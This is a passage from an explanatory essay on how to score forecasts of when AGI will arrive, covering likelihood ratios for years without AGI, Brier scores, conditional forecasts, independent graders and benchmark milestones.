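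Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry turned it into a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for AGI could similarly attract the funding that makes it come true, or prompt regulation that delays AGI. A grader can still score the date, but the score is a weaker measure of how well the forecaster understood AI.

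### What can non-arrival tell us?

Years without AGI provide some evidence if forecasters have stated how likely it was to arrive in each of them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 3.4%, the rate that makes the median wait twenty years. Each year without AGI favours the second forecaster, who thought it more likely that AGI would not arrive. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the probability the second forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the first gave.

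| Years without AGI | Chance according to the 20% forecaster | Chance according to the 3.4% forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 51% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 84% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11% | 71% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 1% | 50% | 43 |

Someone who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should be 64% confident in the cautious one after three years without the predicted event, and 87% confident after ten. Three such years are therefore only weak evidence against the bold forecaster, and one year is far too soon to mock them.

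Waiting does little to show which of two cautious forecasters is right. A 2.1% rate roughly matches the 2026 expert panel's dates. After ten years without AGI, the likelihood ratio between that rate and the 3.4% rate is only 1.1, and it takes more than fifty years to reach 2. Non-arrival can discredit people who expect AGI very soon, but we can't learn from it within a working lifetime whether 2045 was a better median than 2060.

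If AGI arrives, the arrival year favours the bold forecaster by a factor of 0.20/0.034, or about 5.9, but each earlier year without AGI reduces that advantage. The bold forecaster would be ahead by a factor of four if AGI arrived in the third year, and almost level with the other forecaster if it arrived in the tenth.

All these calculations depend on people agreeing about whether AGI has arrived. A grader who accepts Forrester's ruling would count 2026 as a large success for the bold forecaster, while one who agrees with Halperin would count it as another year without AGI. A dispute about the definition can affect a forecaster's grade more than several years of waiting.

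### How can forecasters make their claims easier to score?

#### Probabilities for each year

The simplest improvement is to state a probability for every year, or for enough years that a grader can work out the rest. The grader can then score the forecast every January. After a year without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance of arriving that year has a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04, and one who gave it 3.4% has a score of about 0.001.

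The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster wins. Suppose AGI arrives in the tenth year. The forecaster who said 20% every year has an average Brier score of (9 × 0.04 + 0.64)/10 = 0.100 and narrowly loses to the one who said 3.4%, who averages 0.094. The likelihood ratio narrowly favors the 20% forecaster instead. A third forecaster who said 0% every year would also average 0.100 on the Brier score, but the likelihood ratio would rule that forecaster out completely for having called the event impossible. For a rare event that happens once, the Brier score penalizes "never" too lightly, so graders should also use the likelihood ratio and say so in advance.

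#### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters often explain a miss by saying that something unexpected happened first. Conditional forecasts make them state their assumptions beforehand. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts also because a government can't tell from a bare probability whether its decisions would change the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 if investment in AI keeps growing and 15% if it stalls, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it keeps growing. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%. If investment stalls and AGI doesn't arrive, the overall forecast scores 0.22. Scoring the parts separately gives 0.02 for the 15% forecast for AGI and 0.49 for the 70% forecast for investment growth, which suggests that the forecaster misjudged investment but may have been right about AI.

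The condition needs as careful a definition as the event. The researcher survey's assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption" could excuse almost any miss after a war or a pandemic. Conditional forecasts can also take a very long time to score. Metaculus asks a series of questions about the world five years after AGI, such as what share of Americans will have jobs (a median of about 40%) and whether humans will be extinct (1%). Nobody can resolve these until five years after a ruling that AGI has arrived, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

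#### Independent graders

Kurzweil and his graders disagreed widely about the same predictions, so it matters who makes the ruling, especially when money depends on it. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were originally to last until AGI arrived, and OpenAI's own board was reportedly to decide when that was. In October 2025 the companies changed the rules, and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Willison, a programmer who tracked the clause on his blog until it ended, quotes a provision that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel was a clear improvement, though it could rule only after OpenAI declared AGI.

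Tests also need to be independent. Several forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 were about FrontierMath scores. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for this benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. They also describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and outside researchers to test influential models of AI progress as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

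#### Milestones before AGI

Milestones give graders many outcomes they can score soon. The main objection is that skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to arrival dates. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster can be well calibrated on whether an AI will score above 90% on a test by next year but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. The evidence so far supports this, since people with early and late dates for AGI were about equally accurate on AI Digest's benchmark questions.

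A high benchmark score can also leave open whether AGI has arrived. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar games and work out their goals. The best models scored about 1% before Astra, which reached 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. Forrester took this as evidence that AGI had arrived, but Halperin still thought it plainly hadn't. For his own test, he asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

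AI's uneven abilities are part of the difficulty. Sarma and colleagues write that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%.

The objection is much weaker against milestones that are steps in the forecaster's own argument. Some people expect AGI by about 2030 because they think AI will soon do most AI research. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for the point when AI systems have substantially automated more than half of that research. If that doesn't happen in time, the argument for the early date is in doubt, however well AI does on exam questions. Defining "substantially automated" would take work, and the best data are inside AI companies.

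A milestone like this can also separate forecasters sooner than waiting for AGI does. Suppose a forecaster who expects AGI soon gives the milestone a 70% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and one who expects AGI much later gives it 20%. If it happens by then, the likelihood ratio is 3.5 in favour of the first forecaster, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 2.7 in favour of the second. Either result is stronger evidence than three years without AGI in the earlier example, although it is direct evidence only about their forecasts of the milestone.

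To connect the milestone to AGI, each forecaster would have to say in advance how the result would change their date. For example, one might give a median of 2032 if AI does half of AI research by the end of 2028, and 2045 if it doesn't. Anyone could then check in January 2029 whether the forecaster had changed their date as promised.
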